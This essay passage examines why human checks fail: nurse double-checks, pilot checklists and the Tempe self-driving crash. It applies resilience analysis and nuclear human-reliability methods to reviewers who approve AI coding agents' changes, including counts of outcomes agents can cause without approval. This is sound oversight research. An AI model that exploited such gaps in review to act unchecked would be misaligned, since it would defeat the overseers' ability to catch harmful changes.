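Many hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. At a children's hospital in Sydney, the policy required the second nurse to do this check independently, by comparing the medicine with the order and verifying the dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In 2016, seven trained observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications watched 298 nurses on nine wards give 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses had been double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts to find errors.

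The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Two nurses completed one for 93.5% of them, but the second check was independent for only 36 doses (1.0%). In the other completed double-checks, the first nurse passed on some detail that the second was supposed to verify, such as the name of the drug. Researchers call this a primed check.

Primed checks did not measurably reduce errors. The observers' notes showed 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses had double-checked and 71 when they had skipped the check or left it incomplete. After adjustment for the nurse, the patient and the working conditions, the odds ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.21, so a modest benefit is possible. The nurses knew that someone was watching, which if anything should have made them more careful.

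The nurses did so few independent checks that these data can't show whether such checks would have worked. In a small simulation with planted errors, pairs of nurses assigned to double-check found the errors more often than pairs assigned to a single check (7 of 21 pairs compared with 2 of 22), but most still missed them.

A systematic review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, concludes that checks of this kind tend to confirm what the first nurse expects. It recommends that the second nurse start from the original order and look at the first nurse's work only after finishing. The advice is sensible, but the Sydney hospital's policy already included much the same instruction and a flow chart.

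In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, nurses said they did not follow the double-checking procedure because they lacked staff and time, and because the second check was often superfluous. One explained that the dose had not changed for three shifts: "it was right on Wednesday, it’s still right today". The researchers called the process "performative at best", although it produced the two signatures the hospital required.

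Double-checking was associated with fewer errors when the Sydney policy made it optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of these 1,577 doses, and the error rate was 29 per 100 for those doses and 37 per 100 for the rest. Almost all of these checks were primed too. Nurses with less than two years' experience asked for checks more often, so they may have asked when they were unsure, and colleagues may look harder when asked a real question than when the request is routine. The difference is modest, and these were lower-risk medicines such as creams and vitamins, but it fits the finding that developers look more closely at requests they find unexpected.

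In theatres and on wards alike, the compliance rate depends heavily on the definition:

| Setting | Lenient definition | Strict definition |
|---|---|---|
| Five English hospitals | at least one part of the checklist: 96.7% | all three parts: 62.1% |
| Gynaecological surgery | form in the patient's chart: 93% | every item ticked: 22% |
| Sydney children's hospital | two nurses completed the check: 93.5% | the second check was independent: 1.0% |

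The first section multiplied two reviewers' chances of missing a harmful change, which is valid only if their checks meet the strict definition in the last row. A reviewer who reads the agent's summary, or a colleague's "looks fine to me", before opening the file is doing a primed check.

### Pilots who answer without looking

Airline pilots come closest to full compliance. *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) reports what Berman, an airline pilot, observed from behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. He recorded every departure from the airline's written procedures, however small, and counted 899, or about 15 per flight. Of these, 194 were in using checklists, 391 were in monitoring the aircraft and each other, and 314 were in the flying procedures that checklists and monitoring are meant to protect.

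The fifteen deviations per flight occurred among a very large number of opportunities. One airline's checklists had 197 items, and a pilot could get each of them wrong in several ways. Dismukes and Berman estimate that crews deviated in well under 1% of these opportunities, which implies a compliance rate above 99%.

The other pilot rarely caught a deviation when it did happen. Crews corrected or even mentioned only 18% of them.

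| Type of deviation | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flying procedures | 314 | 35% |
| Checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |

The crews were worst at noticing skipped checks. Pilots left out a required verification 113 times, and the crew noticed once. A skipped check usually leaves no sign, unlike a wrongly set control, which shows on an instrument or sets off a warning.

Some of the checklist deviations would not show up in any record. Pilots often set the controls from memory and then read the checklist to confirm them. In 48 cases crews combined the two steps by setting each control as they read it out, so they answered every item without taking the second look that the procedure was meant to provide. In other cases pilots gave the right response without turning their heads towards the control. Eye-tracking studies at NASA suggest that even turning towards a control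 is weak evidence that a pilot has checked it. A speaker quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation said that pilots sometimes look and don't see, or see what they expect.

Rank also mattered. When monitoring, captains caught 27.9% of the flying pilot's deviations, while first officers caught 12.1%. Dismukes and Berman suggest that first officers may keep quiet about small deviations to avoid a tense cockpit. If so, they noticed some of the deviations counted as missed but didn't mention them. A junior developer who reviews a senior colleague's agent is in a similar position.

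There was only one observer, so nobody could check whether a second would have counted the same deviations. He also recorded trivial ones that a crew might reasonably let pass. Other researchers have reported that a higher share of errors was caught, 36% in an earlier set of airline observations and 63% in a simulator.

Dismukes and Berman traced the consequences of deviations on 31 of the flights, and 89% had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Another 9% put the aircraft in an unwanted state, such as the wrong speed or an unstable approach, and 2% led to further deviations. Flying is safe partly because several safeguards overlap, so one missed check seldom does damage.

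But the safeguards can fail together. In 2005 a Boeing 737 of Helios Airways left Cyprus with its cabin pressure control set to manual. The pilots missed the setting in their preflight procedures, in the checklist before starting the engines, and in the checklist after takeoff. They passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people on board died. If the pilots had a 1% chance of missing the setting at each check and the checks were independent, they would miss it at all three once in every million times it was set wrong. More plausibly, pilots who expect to see a switch in its usual position will see it there three times running. A later section describes a method nuclear engineers have for estimating this kind of dependence.

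Helios was not the only such accident. In *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations* (2008), the same researchers, Dismukes and Berman, examined 27 major American airline accidents between 1987 and 2001 that investigators attributed mainly to the crew. In five of them, the crew forgot a critical task and the checklist did not catch the omission.

### The safety driver in Tempe

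The closest of these cases to overseeing an AI system is a single crash. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had an operator in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and to take control in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in unusual detail and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

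A camera inside the car recorded where the operator looked. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. About six seconds before the impact, the operator looked down. The car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The operator looked up one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

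By a crude measure, the operator complied 66% of the time, but the length of each lapse mattered more than the average. A driver who looks away for a third of the journey, but only for half a second at a time, will usually still see a pedestrian seconds before reaching them. This operator's last look down covered nearly the whole period in which she could have acted, and earlier in the trip, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Similarly, a reviewer who skips every second file may have the same *c* as one who approves everything unread each afternoon, but only the second leaves an agent unwatched for hours at a time.

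The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and added that Uber had made that failure more likely and more dangerous. Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes. Uber gave both jobs to one person after it fitted a tablet that made taking notes easier. Uber's software was designed to suppress hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, partly to give the operator time to take over. Uber had also switched off the car's factory emergency braking while its own system was driving. When Volvo, which built the car, simulated the crash with the factory braking on, the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three.

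So the design relied on an operator who was likely to stop paying attention. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and she had done it 73 times. The NTSB notes that people get worse at noticing an automated system's failures as the system improves.

Uber could have detected phone use, because it recorded its operators on video. It banned phones and treated their use as grounds for dismissal, but managers watched the recordings infrequently, and usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. In the eleven months to February 2018, they still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and nine of them lost their jobs. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever looked at this operator's recordings. She had a clean record and had received a performance award a few months before.

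After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. The 18 violations found in occasional spot-checks suggest that this operator was not the only inattentive one, but one crash is not enough to tell how common such inattention was.

### From these jobs to reviewing AI output

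One reason to expect reviewers of AI to do worse than nurses is that an AI agent's work usually contains far fewer faults. On the Sydney wards, observers counted about 70 errors for every 100 doses that required a double-check, so a nurse who checked properly would have found something wrong often enough to remember why the check exists. Someone who approves an agent's commands may go for months without seeing a dangerous one, and is more like the test-car operator in Tempe or an airport screener watching for weapons.

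People who oversee AI agents also have less time for each item. A double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average. At that pace, one reviewer would need 107 hours a month to check the thousand changes in the earlier example, or about two thirds of a full-time job. People supervising a simulated assistant in Yan's experiment took about eight seconds per action. However, many of an agent's actions can wait until the next day, whereas a flight cannot stop while a pilot finds time for a checklist, and a surgeon cannot leave a patient under anaesthetic until a colleague is free. A company that sets its reviewers a deadline therefore often does so by choice.

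The consequences of a missed check are harder to see in AI oversight than in flying or surgery. A pilot who misses a setting is on board the aircraft, and a surgical team usually hears about it when a patient needs another operation. If a reviewer approves a command that copies customer data to an outside server, the company may never learn of it, let alone trace it to that approval. But visible consequences alone are unlikely to improve compliance much. The Helios pilots missed a setting even though their own lives were at stake, and nearly nine in ten of the deviations that Dismukes and Berman traced had no visible consequence.

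The other obvious difference is professional sanctions. Nurses and pilots can lose their licences, and Uber's operators could lose their jobs, but a developer working on a personal project faces no such penalty for approving an agent's requests without checking them. Sanctions work only if someone detects the violation, which is easier in software than on a hospital ward. Software can record, for every item and at almost no cost, whether a reviewer opened the file and how long it stayed on the screen. Uber also had recordings of its operators, so the logs will help only if somebody reads them.

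## Which reviewers a safety guarantee depends on

Suppose Ana and Ben review the changes that an AI agent proposes to a company's software. If both must approve a change, Ben may still stop a harmful one that Ana approves without checking. If either can approve alone, Ana's unchecked approval is enough to make the harmful change live. The safety guarantee therefore depends on Ana only under the second rule.

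In *Robust Normative Systems*, Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) developed a general method for finding the participants a guarantee depends on. They studied multi-agent systems, in which many people or programs act independently in a shared environment, and called compliance one of the most ignored issues in designing rules for such systems. Their analysis is the same whether a participant breaks a rule because a message about it never arrived, because obeying is not in their interest, or because the participant is a computer virus.

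### The system as a map

The method starts from a map of everything that can happen. Each point is a state, a full description of the situation at one moment. Each arrow between points is a move, labeled with the participant who makes it. Participants move one at a time, and a run of the system is an endless walk along the arrows.

A normative system is a set of arrows that the participants must not use. If everyone obeys, the designer can delete those arrows and check whether the goal holds on the remaining map. If only some participants obey, the designer deletes only the forbidden arrows of those who do. For a software company, the goal might be that no run reaches a state in which a harmful change is live.

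In the simplest protocol, Ana reviews every change alone, and her moves look like this:

| State of the change | Ana's move | Do the rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unread | Read it | Yes |
| Unread | Approve it | No |
| Read and harmless | Approve it | Yes |
| Read and harmful | Approve it | No |
| Read and harmful | Reject it | Yes |

The second row writes Ana's duty to check as a ban on approving anything unread. The ban covers all unread changes because she can't tell harmful changes from harmless ones without reading them. A ban on approving only harmful changes would work on the map, which separates the two before anyone has read them, but Ana couldn't knowingly follow it without reading. If she obeys the broader ban and always recognises harm when she reads, no route on the map leads from a harmful change to a live one. The guarantee fails if she disobeys, because the arrow from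 "unread" to "live" then stays on the map.

The ban doesn't force the reviewer to read anything, because she can obey it by leaving the change alone. The ban is enough to keep harmful changes out, but it doesn't ensure that harmless ones are accepted.

### Why the map needs a "reject" button

Ågotnes and colleagues accept a set of bans as a normative system only if every state still has at least one legal move. Suppose the company's review screen has only an "approve" button. Once Ana has read a change and found it harmful, her only move is to approve it. Banning that move would leave that state with no legal move, so the designer has to add a "reject" button before imposing the ban.

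Ana may also not understand a change she opens, perhaps because it is written in Go. If the rules treat such a change as unread, she must not approve it, but she has no particular reason to reject it either. A button that puts the change on hold or passes it to a colleague gives her an honest option. Without either button, she is close to the situational violation described earlier, where nobody could get the job done by following the rules.

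The 2008 requirement is a little too weak for human reviewers. It requires only that somebody has a legal move, so the map would pass if the AI agent could withdraw its request while Ana had no legal move. A later paper in the same tradition, *Big, but not unruly* (2014), requires a legal move for every participant in every state, which is the better standard for a protocol that people have to work under.

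The "hold" button must also keep a change from going live. If the software approves any change that has waited for an hour, the map contains an arrow from "held" to "live" that the software controls. A harmful change can then go live even if Ana follows every rule.

### Sufficient and necessary groups

With several participants, the designer can check which groups preserve the goal by obeying. A group is sufficient if the goal holds whenever all its members obey, whether or not anyone else does. A group is necessary if the goal can hold only when all its members obey. A normative system is *k*-sufficient if any *k* participants form a sufficient group. Its resilience is the largest number of participants, whoever they are, who can break the rules without the goal being lost.

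Ågotnes and colleagues illustrate these terms with four people who share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Person *a* needs the printer and a PC, *b* needs the printer and a scanner, *c* needs a scanner and a PC, and *d* needs only a scanner. The rule is that anyone who holds everything they need must put it all back at their next turn. The goal is for all four to repeatedly get what they need.

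If *a* keeps the printer, *b* never gets it, and if *b* keeps it, *a* never gets it, so both are necessary. They are not sufficient, because *c* and *d* could each keep a scanner and leave *b* without one. If either *c* or *d* also obeys, one scanner stays in circulation and the goal holds, so the sufficient groups are those that contain *a*, *b* and at least one of *c* and *d*.

The resilience is 0 because *a* alone can wreck the arrangement. Resilience describes the worst choice of rule-breakers, so it doesn't matter that neither *c* nor *d* can do any damage alone. If *a* goes home, the resilience rises to 1. If all four people need only a PC, it is 2, because two of them can keep a PC forever while the other two take turns with the third.

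### Requiring *k* approvals out of *n*

Suppose *n* reviewers can access each change, and a change goes live once *k* of them approve it. An obedient reviewer reads each change before approving it and, we assume for now, always recognises harm. Only disobedient reviewers will then approve a harmful change, so *k* of them can put it live but *k* − 1 cannot. The resilience is therefore *k* − 1, and any *n* − *k* + 1 obedient reviewers are enough to block harmful changes.

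Here are the results for three reviewers:

| Approvals needed | Reviewers who can disobey before harm gets through | Obedient reviewers needed | Reviewers who can be away before work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If any one reviewer can approve a change, the safety guarantee depends on every reviewer in the pool. Adding a tenth reviewer weakens the guarantee because it then depends on ten people instead of nine. The tenth reviewer helps with the workload but also creates another way for harmful changes to be approved, without adding a second check on them.

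Two reviewers who split the files between them also have a resilience of 0. If Ana takes the website and Ben takes the payment system, each change has a single reviewer, and both people are necessary. This is still safer than letting either of them approve any change. With split files, Ana's disobedience exposes only the website, whereas in a shared pool it exposes any change she reaches first. Resilience is the same in both cases because a single harmful change is enough to fail the goal.

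The last column of the table shows how many reviewers can be away without stopping work. This is at most *n* − *k*, because work continues only if *k* reviewers are available. Each extra required approval lets one more reviewer disobey safely but one fewer be away, so the two numbers always add up to *n* − 1. If all three reviewers must approve, the company is protected as long as one of them obeys, but any absence stops every change, including urgent repairs.

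A designer may want to guarantee both that harmful changes never go live and that harmless ones always do eventually. The rules then also have to forbid reviewers from leaving a change undecided forever. This protocol can tolerate up to the smaller of *k* − 1 and *n* − *k* rule-breakers, whatever they do. With two reviewers, it can tolerate none, whether it requires one approval or two. Tolerating one rule-breaker takes at least three reviewers, with two approvals required, and tolerating two takes at least five, with three approvals required.

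In practice the position is somewhat better, because a reviewer who approves everything never holds up the work and one who never answers never lets harm through. A team of three that needs two approvals can have one of each and still prevent harm without holding up the work, provided the third member follows the protocol.

A company can also require more approvals only where mistakes would be serious. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) proposes that riskier changes by AI agents should need stronger safeguards, such as more approvals, more varied evaluators or a human review. The delays then affect the changes where resilience matters most.

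Resilience comes from checks that look redundant when everyone complies. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge point out in *Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance* that if a designer strips a normative system down to the bans the goal strictly needs, the goal then depends on the compliance of everyone those bans restrict. A manager who removes a second approval because the first reviewer "already covers it" does the same thing. The second approval adds nothing as long as the first reviewer complies, so it is an easy target for anyone trying to speed up the process.

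### Vetoes and mixed conditions

When some reviewers have more power than others, safety depends on which reviewers obey as well as how many. Suppose Chloe joins Ana and Ben. Two approvals are still enough to put a change live unless Chloe blocks it, and every change must wait for her answer. No harmful change goes live if Chloe obeys, or if Ana and Ben both do. The resilience is 1, the same as without the veto, because Chloe and one colleague could still let a harmful change through. But Ana and Ben can now both disobey without harm, as long as Chloe obeys. The drawback is that no change can go live while Chloe is away.

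Many safety arguments have the same form as this example from Ågotnes and colleagues: a plant will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. They express such arguments as conditions on the group that complies, and show that these conditions can describe any pattern of robustness, although a condition may be as long as a list of every group whose compliance is enough.

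Writing out the condition shows where another safeguard would help. With two sensors, two valves and a shutdown, the plant can safely lose any one component, but not both sensors. A third valve wouldn't change that. A third sensor would raise the resilience to 2, because the safeguards would then fail only if the plant lost all three sensors, or both valves and the shutdown. A company that relies on monitors to raise an alarm, and on an engineer or an automatic cut-off to stop an AI agent, can do the same calculation. If it has only one monitor, its resilience is 0 however many engineers are on call.

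Power indices, which come from the study of voting, measure how much each participant affects the result. A participant's Banzhaf index is the share of cases in which their obedience decides the result, counting every combination of the others obeying or disobeying as one case. Ana and Ben can obey or disobey in four combinations. Chloe's obedience decides the result in all but the one where both obey, so her index is 3/4. Ana's obedience decides the result only when Ben obeys and Chloe doesn't, so her index is 1/4, and Ben's is the same.

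A designer will usually want to spread this power fairly evenly, because a reviewer with a very high index may be a bottleneck or a single point of failure. But the index is useful only for comparing reviewers within one protocol. In a pool of ten people where anyone may approve, each reviewer is decisive only if the other nine all obey, which happens in one of the 512 possible combinations of their behavior. Each reviewer's index is therefore about 0.002, even though the guarantee depends on all ten. It is this low because it weights all combinations equally, and in nearly all of them somebody else has already broken the guarantee.

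### What today's coding agents require

*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar analysis to three coding agents. It listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords, and identified the smallest groups of participants that could cause each one. The participants were the AI assistant, the user and, in some settings, a second AI that reviews requests.

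Unlike the sufficient groups above, which can prevent an outcome, these groups can cause one. Obedient participants prevent a harmful outcome when every group that could cause it includes at least one of them.

In the mode where OpenAI's Codex asks for approval, 597 of the outcomes were possible. The assistant could bring about 318 of them alone and needed the user for the other 279. For those 279, a user who approves without reading removes the only check on a misbehaving assistant. The user's diligence makes no difference to the 318 that the assistant could bring about alone. Chen and colleagues did not rate how harmful each outcome would be, so some of these are probably things users are happy to leave to the assistant. In Full Access mode, the assistant could bring about all 599 outcomes alone.

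Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, can require more parties to agree. In its default mode, 473 of the 552 possible outcomes needed the user's confirmation. With an AI reviewer switched on, those 473 needed the agreement of the assistant, the user and the reviewer. If the assistant then proposes something harmful and either the user or the reviewer mistakenly approves it, the other can still stop it. In Codex's approval mode, one mistaken approval is enough to let the harmful proposal through.

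Adding AI agents doesn't necessarily add checks. Codex's assistant can start further assistants with the same powers. As with the pool of reviewers, each new assistant can act alone wherever the original could. In OpenCode, the third system, a single participant could bring about each of the 537 possible outcomes, even in a mode meant mainly for planning.

These figures describe what each system formally requires. Chen and colleagues count a reviewer as a full participant "regardless of its independence or diligence", so a user who clicks through every prompt counts the same as one who reads them all. Chen and colleagues may also have missed some routes to an outcome, so that outcome could need fewer participants than they report.

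### When more obedience makes things worse

For goals of the form "harm never happens", a guarantee gets stronger, or at least no weaker, as more people obey, as one would expect. Such a goal is a statement about every run on the map. Obedience deletes arrows, which removes runs and never creates new ones, so if the statement was true of every run before, it is still true of those that remain.

A guarantee that holds when one reviewer obeys the rules can fail when more do, if the goal has the form "a fix remains possible". Suppose a harmful change is already live one night and a repair is ready. Ana, who is on call, could break the rules by installing it without approval, and Ben could break them by approving it without understanding it. If only one of them obeys, the repair can still go in through the other. If both obey, they can only wait. A sufficient group has to preserve the goal when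 others obey too, so Ana's obedience is not sufficient here, even though the goal holds when she is the only one who obeys.

The remedy is to give people a permitted way out, for example by letting any engineer undo the most recent change without approval. A company that tests only whether its protocol keeps harm out won't discover that it needs this.

The kind of goal also affects how hard it is to check a guarantee. To check whether a named group is sufficient to keep harm out, a computer needs to examine only the worst case, in which that group obeys and nobody else does, because a goal that holds then also holds when others join in. Ågotnes and colleagues show that this takes polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the map's size and is usually manageable.

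For goals in general, the computer may have to check every combination of other people who might obey. There are about a million combinations with twenty other people and about a trillion with forty. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that deciding whether a goal survives every combination is co-NP-complete. A combination that defeats the goal is quick to verify once found, but under standard assumptions no method can quickly rule out all such combinations in every case. In their proof, each participant stands for a variable in a logical formula, which is false if the participant obeys and true if they disobey. The goal survives every combination if and only if the formula is true for all values of its variables, and deciding that is known to be hard.

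The shortcut for "harm never happens" goals applies to one named group, but resilience is harder to compute because it concerns every group of a given size. For these goals, resilience is one less than the smallest number of people who could make harm possible by breaking rules. Suppose a change needs a signature for security from Ana or Ben, one for legal matters from Ben or Chloe, and one for release from Ana or Chloe. Two people can supply all three signatures, since Ana can sign for security and release and Ben for legal matters. The resilience is therefore 1, whereas it would be 2 if three different people had to sign.

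Finding the fewest people who can sign at every checkpoint is a version of the set cover problem, which is hard when there are many people and many checkpoints. *On Efficient Data Transfers Across Geographically Dispersed Datacenters* (2019) uses set cover to prove that finding a network path whose links carry the fewest different labels is also NP-hard. Broersma, Li and colleagues prove the same result for colours instead of labels in *Paths and cycles in colored graphs*. If each colour stands for a person who breaks a rule, the path with the fewest colours is the easiest way for harm to get through.

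Few companies will run into this difficulty. To find out whether any two of its 100 reviewers could let a harmful change through, a firm has to test 4,950 pairs, and each test is quick. If the reviewers are interchangeable, as in the *k*-of-*n* protocol, only the number who obey matters, so there are just *n* + 1 cases. In *NORMC*, Kaźmierczak, Pedersen and Ågotnes describe a program that tests compliance properties of this kind automatically, although they intend it mainly for learning and exploration.

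A company may know which three people it can rely on and want a set of rules that works whenever those three obey. Ågotnes and colleagues show that, under the same standard assumptions, deciding whether any such rules exist is harder than checking rules already written. In practice, the company is likely to struggle first with drawing the map, where a missing arrow can make a guarantee look sound when it isn't.

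### Reviewers who obey some of the time

The model divides people into those who always obey and those who may do anything, but most real reviewers fall in between. In the thousand-changes example, where two reviewers must both approve, the resilience is 1. If each reviewer skips one check in ten, both count as disobedient. Two disobedient reviewers exceed the resilience, so the model gives no guarantee, even though two reviewers who each comply 90% of the time still provide some protection.

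The model also cannot represent a reviewer who starts carefully and tires. In the longer paper, Ågotnes and colleagues can describe someone who begins to obey partway through a run, but not someone who stops, because the model never restores a person's forbidden arrows to the map after removing them. They suggest adding a way to release people from compliance. That would help to describe the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

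Imperfect detection causes a worse problem. The calculation above assumed that an obedient reviewer always recognises harm. If such a reviewer can miss it, the goal fails even on the fully obedient map. Resilience is then undefined rather than 0, because there is no guarantee to break. No reviewer in the experiments described earlier was perfect, so "no harmful change ever goes live" was never guaranteed in them.

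Some researchers have moved away from dividing people strictly into obedient and disobedient. The logic in *Specifying Robustness* (2013) deals with failures rather than the people responsible for them. This suits a reviewer who slips once, but if a team reviews a thousand changes in a month, its total slips will soon exceed any small limit, even if no two occur on the same change. *Resilience to Non-Compliance in Coupled Cooperating Systems* (2024) treats non-compliance as a matter of degree, and calculates how far a participant's neighbours can fall short in total before that participant can no longer keep itself safe. The calculation relies on equations for how participants affect one another, and it is hard to see what those equations would be for a team of reviewers.

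In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues rank violations by severity and allow for fallback duties that apply after a violation. In their example, a drone, a helicopter and a patrol boat guard a restricted area. Letting an intruder go unreported is more serious than giving away the drone's position, so the designer can test whether the mission succeeds despite all the minor violations. A software company could likewise treat an unread change to a help page as less serious than an unread change to the payment system, which is closer to how the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues already direct their attention.

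The 2008 model is simplest to apply to partial compliance one change at a time. Each reviewer either checks a given change or skips it, so the split into obedient and disobedient reviewers fits. With two required approvals and perfect detection, a harmful change can go live only if both reviewers skip it. If each reviewer independently skips one check in ten, both will skip about 10 of the 1,000 changes each month, and the guarantee covers the other 990 or so. If both skip the same hundred changes because those arrive late on a Friday, the guarantee covers only 900.

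## Calculating the chance that human checks fail

The map of Ana's and Ben's moves shows who could let a harmful change through, but not how likely they are to do so. Nuclear engineers have estimated such probabilities since the 1970s, because a reactor's safety depends partly on people opening the right valve or noticing a wrong reading. Their method, human reliability analysis, covers the human part of the risk assessments that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses when making decisions.

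### From a task to a number

*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Kelly and Boring, 2009), a training course for the NRC, divides the analysis into three phases. Analysts identify the errors people could make, add them to a model of the whole system, and estimate a human error probability for each. This is the chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions.

Suppose an analyst wants to know how often Ana will let a harmful change through. The analyst splits her review into steps and draws an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever a step can succeed or fail. With invented probabilities, the tree gives these results:

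| Step | Chance that Ana fails at this step | Chance that the review fails here |
|---|---|---|
| Open the change and read it | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Recognise the harm | 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Press "reject", not "approve" | 0.003 | 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.003 ≈ 0.002 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the probabilities along one branch. The figures add up to about 0.19, the same miss rate as in the thousand-changes example at *c* = *d* = 0.9, which ignored slips of the hand. A better-designed button would hardly help, since it could lower the miss rate by at most 0.002.

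The analyst then adjusts for conditions such as noise, fatigue or bad labels, known as performance shaping factors. If fatigue makes Ana fail to recognise harm twice as often, the total rises to about 0.28. The arithmetic is simple, but reliable estimates to use in it are hard to find.

### The handbook's estimates

For more than forty years, many analysts have taken their numbers from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, published it first as a draft for comment. The draft includes these estimates for people who check equipment or other people's work, and for people who ignore written procedures:

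| Failure | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A supervisor believes that an operator carried out a spoken instruction, but the operator didn't | 0.9 | 0.8 to 0.99 |
| An inspector overlooks a wrong setting while ticking off each item as they look at it | 0.01 | 0.005 to 0.05 |
| An inspector overlooks a wrong setting while ticking off several items after looking at several | 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| An inspector ticks items off in batches when the checklist should be used one item at a time | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
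| A maintenance worker doesn't use the written procedure | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.9 |
| A control room operator doesn't use the written procedure | 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.1 |

The supervisor's 0.9 chance of missing an error follows from how reliable operators are. Swain and Guttmann estimate that an operator forgets a single spoken instruction about once in a thousand times. Supervisors therefore expect the operator to have followed it and seldom check, which leaves perhaps a 10% chance that something else will alert them. The probability that the operator forgets and the supervisor misses it is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, which Swain and Guttmann round up to 0.001. They deliberately round away the supervisor's contribution because an analyst might otherwise conclude that supervisors catch most of their crew's critical errors. Someone who approves the work of an AI agent that is nearly always right is in much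 the same position as the supervisor.

These estimates rest heavily on judgement. For written procedures, Swain and Guttmann drew on their own visits to nuclear plants, a study of incident reports, and an investigation of the Three Mile Island accident. The supervisor's 0.9 comes from reasoning about how supervisors behave, without any count of how many noticed. The range for maintenance workers who ignore their procedures, 0.05 to 0.9, is so wide that it suggests nobody knew the true figure. Asking experts was an accepted way to fill such gaps, and Seaver and Stillwell (1983) wrote a guide to it, *Procedures for Using Expert Judgment to Estimate Human Error Probabilities*.

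Swain and Guttmann make modest claims for their numbers, recommending them for comparing one arrangement of equipment and procedures with another, and for rough comparisons between plants. An AI company could reasonably use the tenfold difference between ticking items one at a time and ticking them in batches to choose between those designs for its review screen. It would be much less reasonable to use 0.01 as its own reviewers' miss rate in a safety argument.

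### IDHEAS and its data

NRC staff have since developed a method called the Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS), partly because they were unhappy with the evidence behind older methods. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty methods of human reliability analysis worldwide. They say many lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainty is sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions.

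Xing and colleagues gathered data from plant operations, simulators, other industries, laboratory experiments and expert judgement, and sorted them into 27 tables. Twenty cover conditions that affect performance, such as mental fatigue, time pressure and interruptions. The others include the lowest error rates people achieve, how one action's failure affects another, and how often people recover from errors.

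An analyst who uses IDHEAS also describes failures in more detail, because the method divides a person's work into detecting information, understanding it, deciding, acting, and coordinating with other teams. A reviewer fails at detection if they never see the line that deletes a database, and at understanding if they read the line but don't grasp what it does. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants in five tasks had proof of the defect on screen and did not recognise it, so highlighting suspicious lines would not have helped them.

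The method also includes a separate probability of running out of time, which depends on how much time a person needs and how much is available. A competent reviewer who needs two minutes to check a change but has only one will often fail, and training in how to spot faults won't prevent that.

This is a better foundation than THERP had, but the data come from plant operators, who follow tested procedures in a control room they know well. A reviewer of an AI agent may face an unfamiliar command with no procedure for judging it, so an analyst who uses these tables still has to decide how far the data apply to that reviewer.

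### Do the numbers include deliberate skipping?

Kelly and Boring offer several definitions of human error, one of which includes "intentional action or circumvention". By that definition, a reviewer who approves a change without reading it has made an error, and the analysis should include its probability.

Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) explain in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* that nuclear risk assessments assume operators trust and follow their procedures, so deliberate violations are "not typically modeled". The assumption is practical because analysts work out how an accident would unfold by following the steps operators are supposed to take. If operators might do anything, analysts can't limit the scenarios they have to consider.

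Swain and Guttmann account for some skipping in their entries for unused procedures and batch ticking, but they don't separate people who forget from people who choose not to bother. If half of inspectors tick items off in batches, the average chance of overlooking a wrong setting is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.055, more than five times the chance for an inspector who does the job properly. Some commenters on the handbook thought even this was too optimistic, because they doubted that half of inspectors use a checklist correctly.

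An analyst who borrows a human error probability for an AI oversight protocol needs to find out whether it describes people who did the check or everyone who was supposed to do it. If it describes only people who did the check, it estimates only 1 − *d*, and the analyst has to add the effect of skipped checks separately.

### When one miss makes the next more likely

The thousand-changes example squared a reviewer's miss probability, which assumes that Ben's chance of a miss is the same whether or not Ana misses. Human reliability analysts call two failures dependent when one changes the chance of the other. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with an equation for the chance that a person fails at a task after a failure at the previous one.

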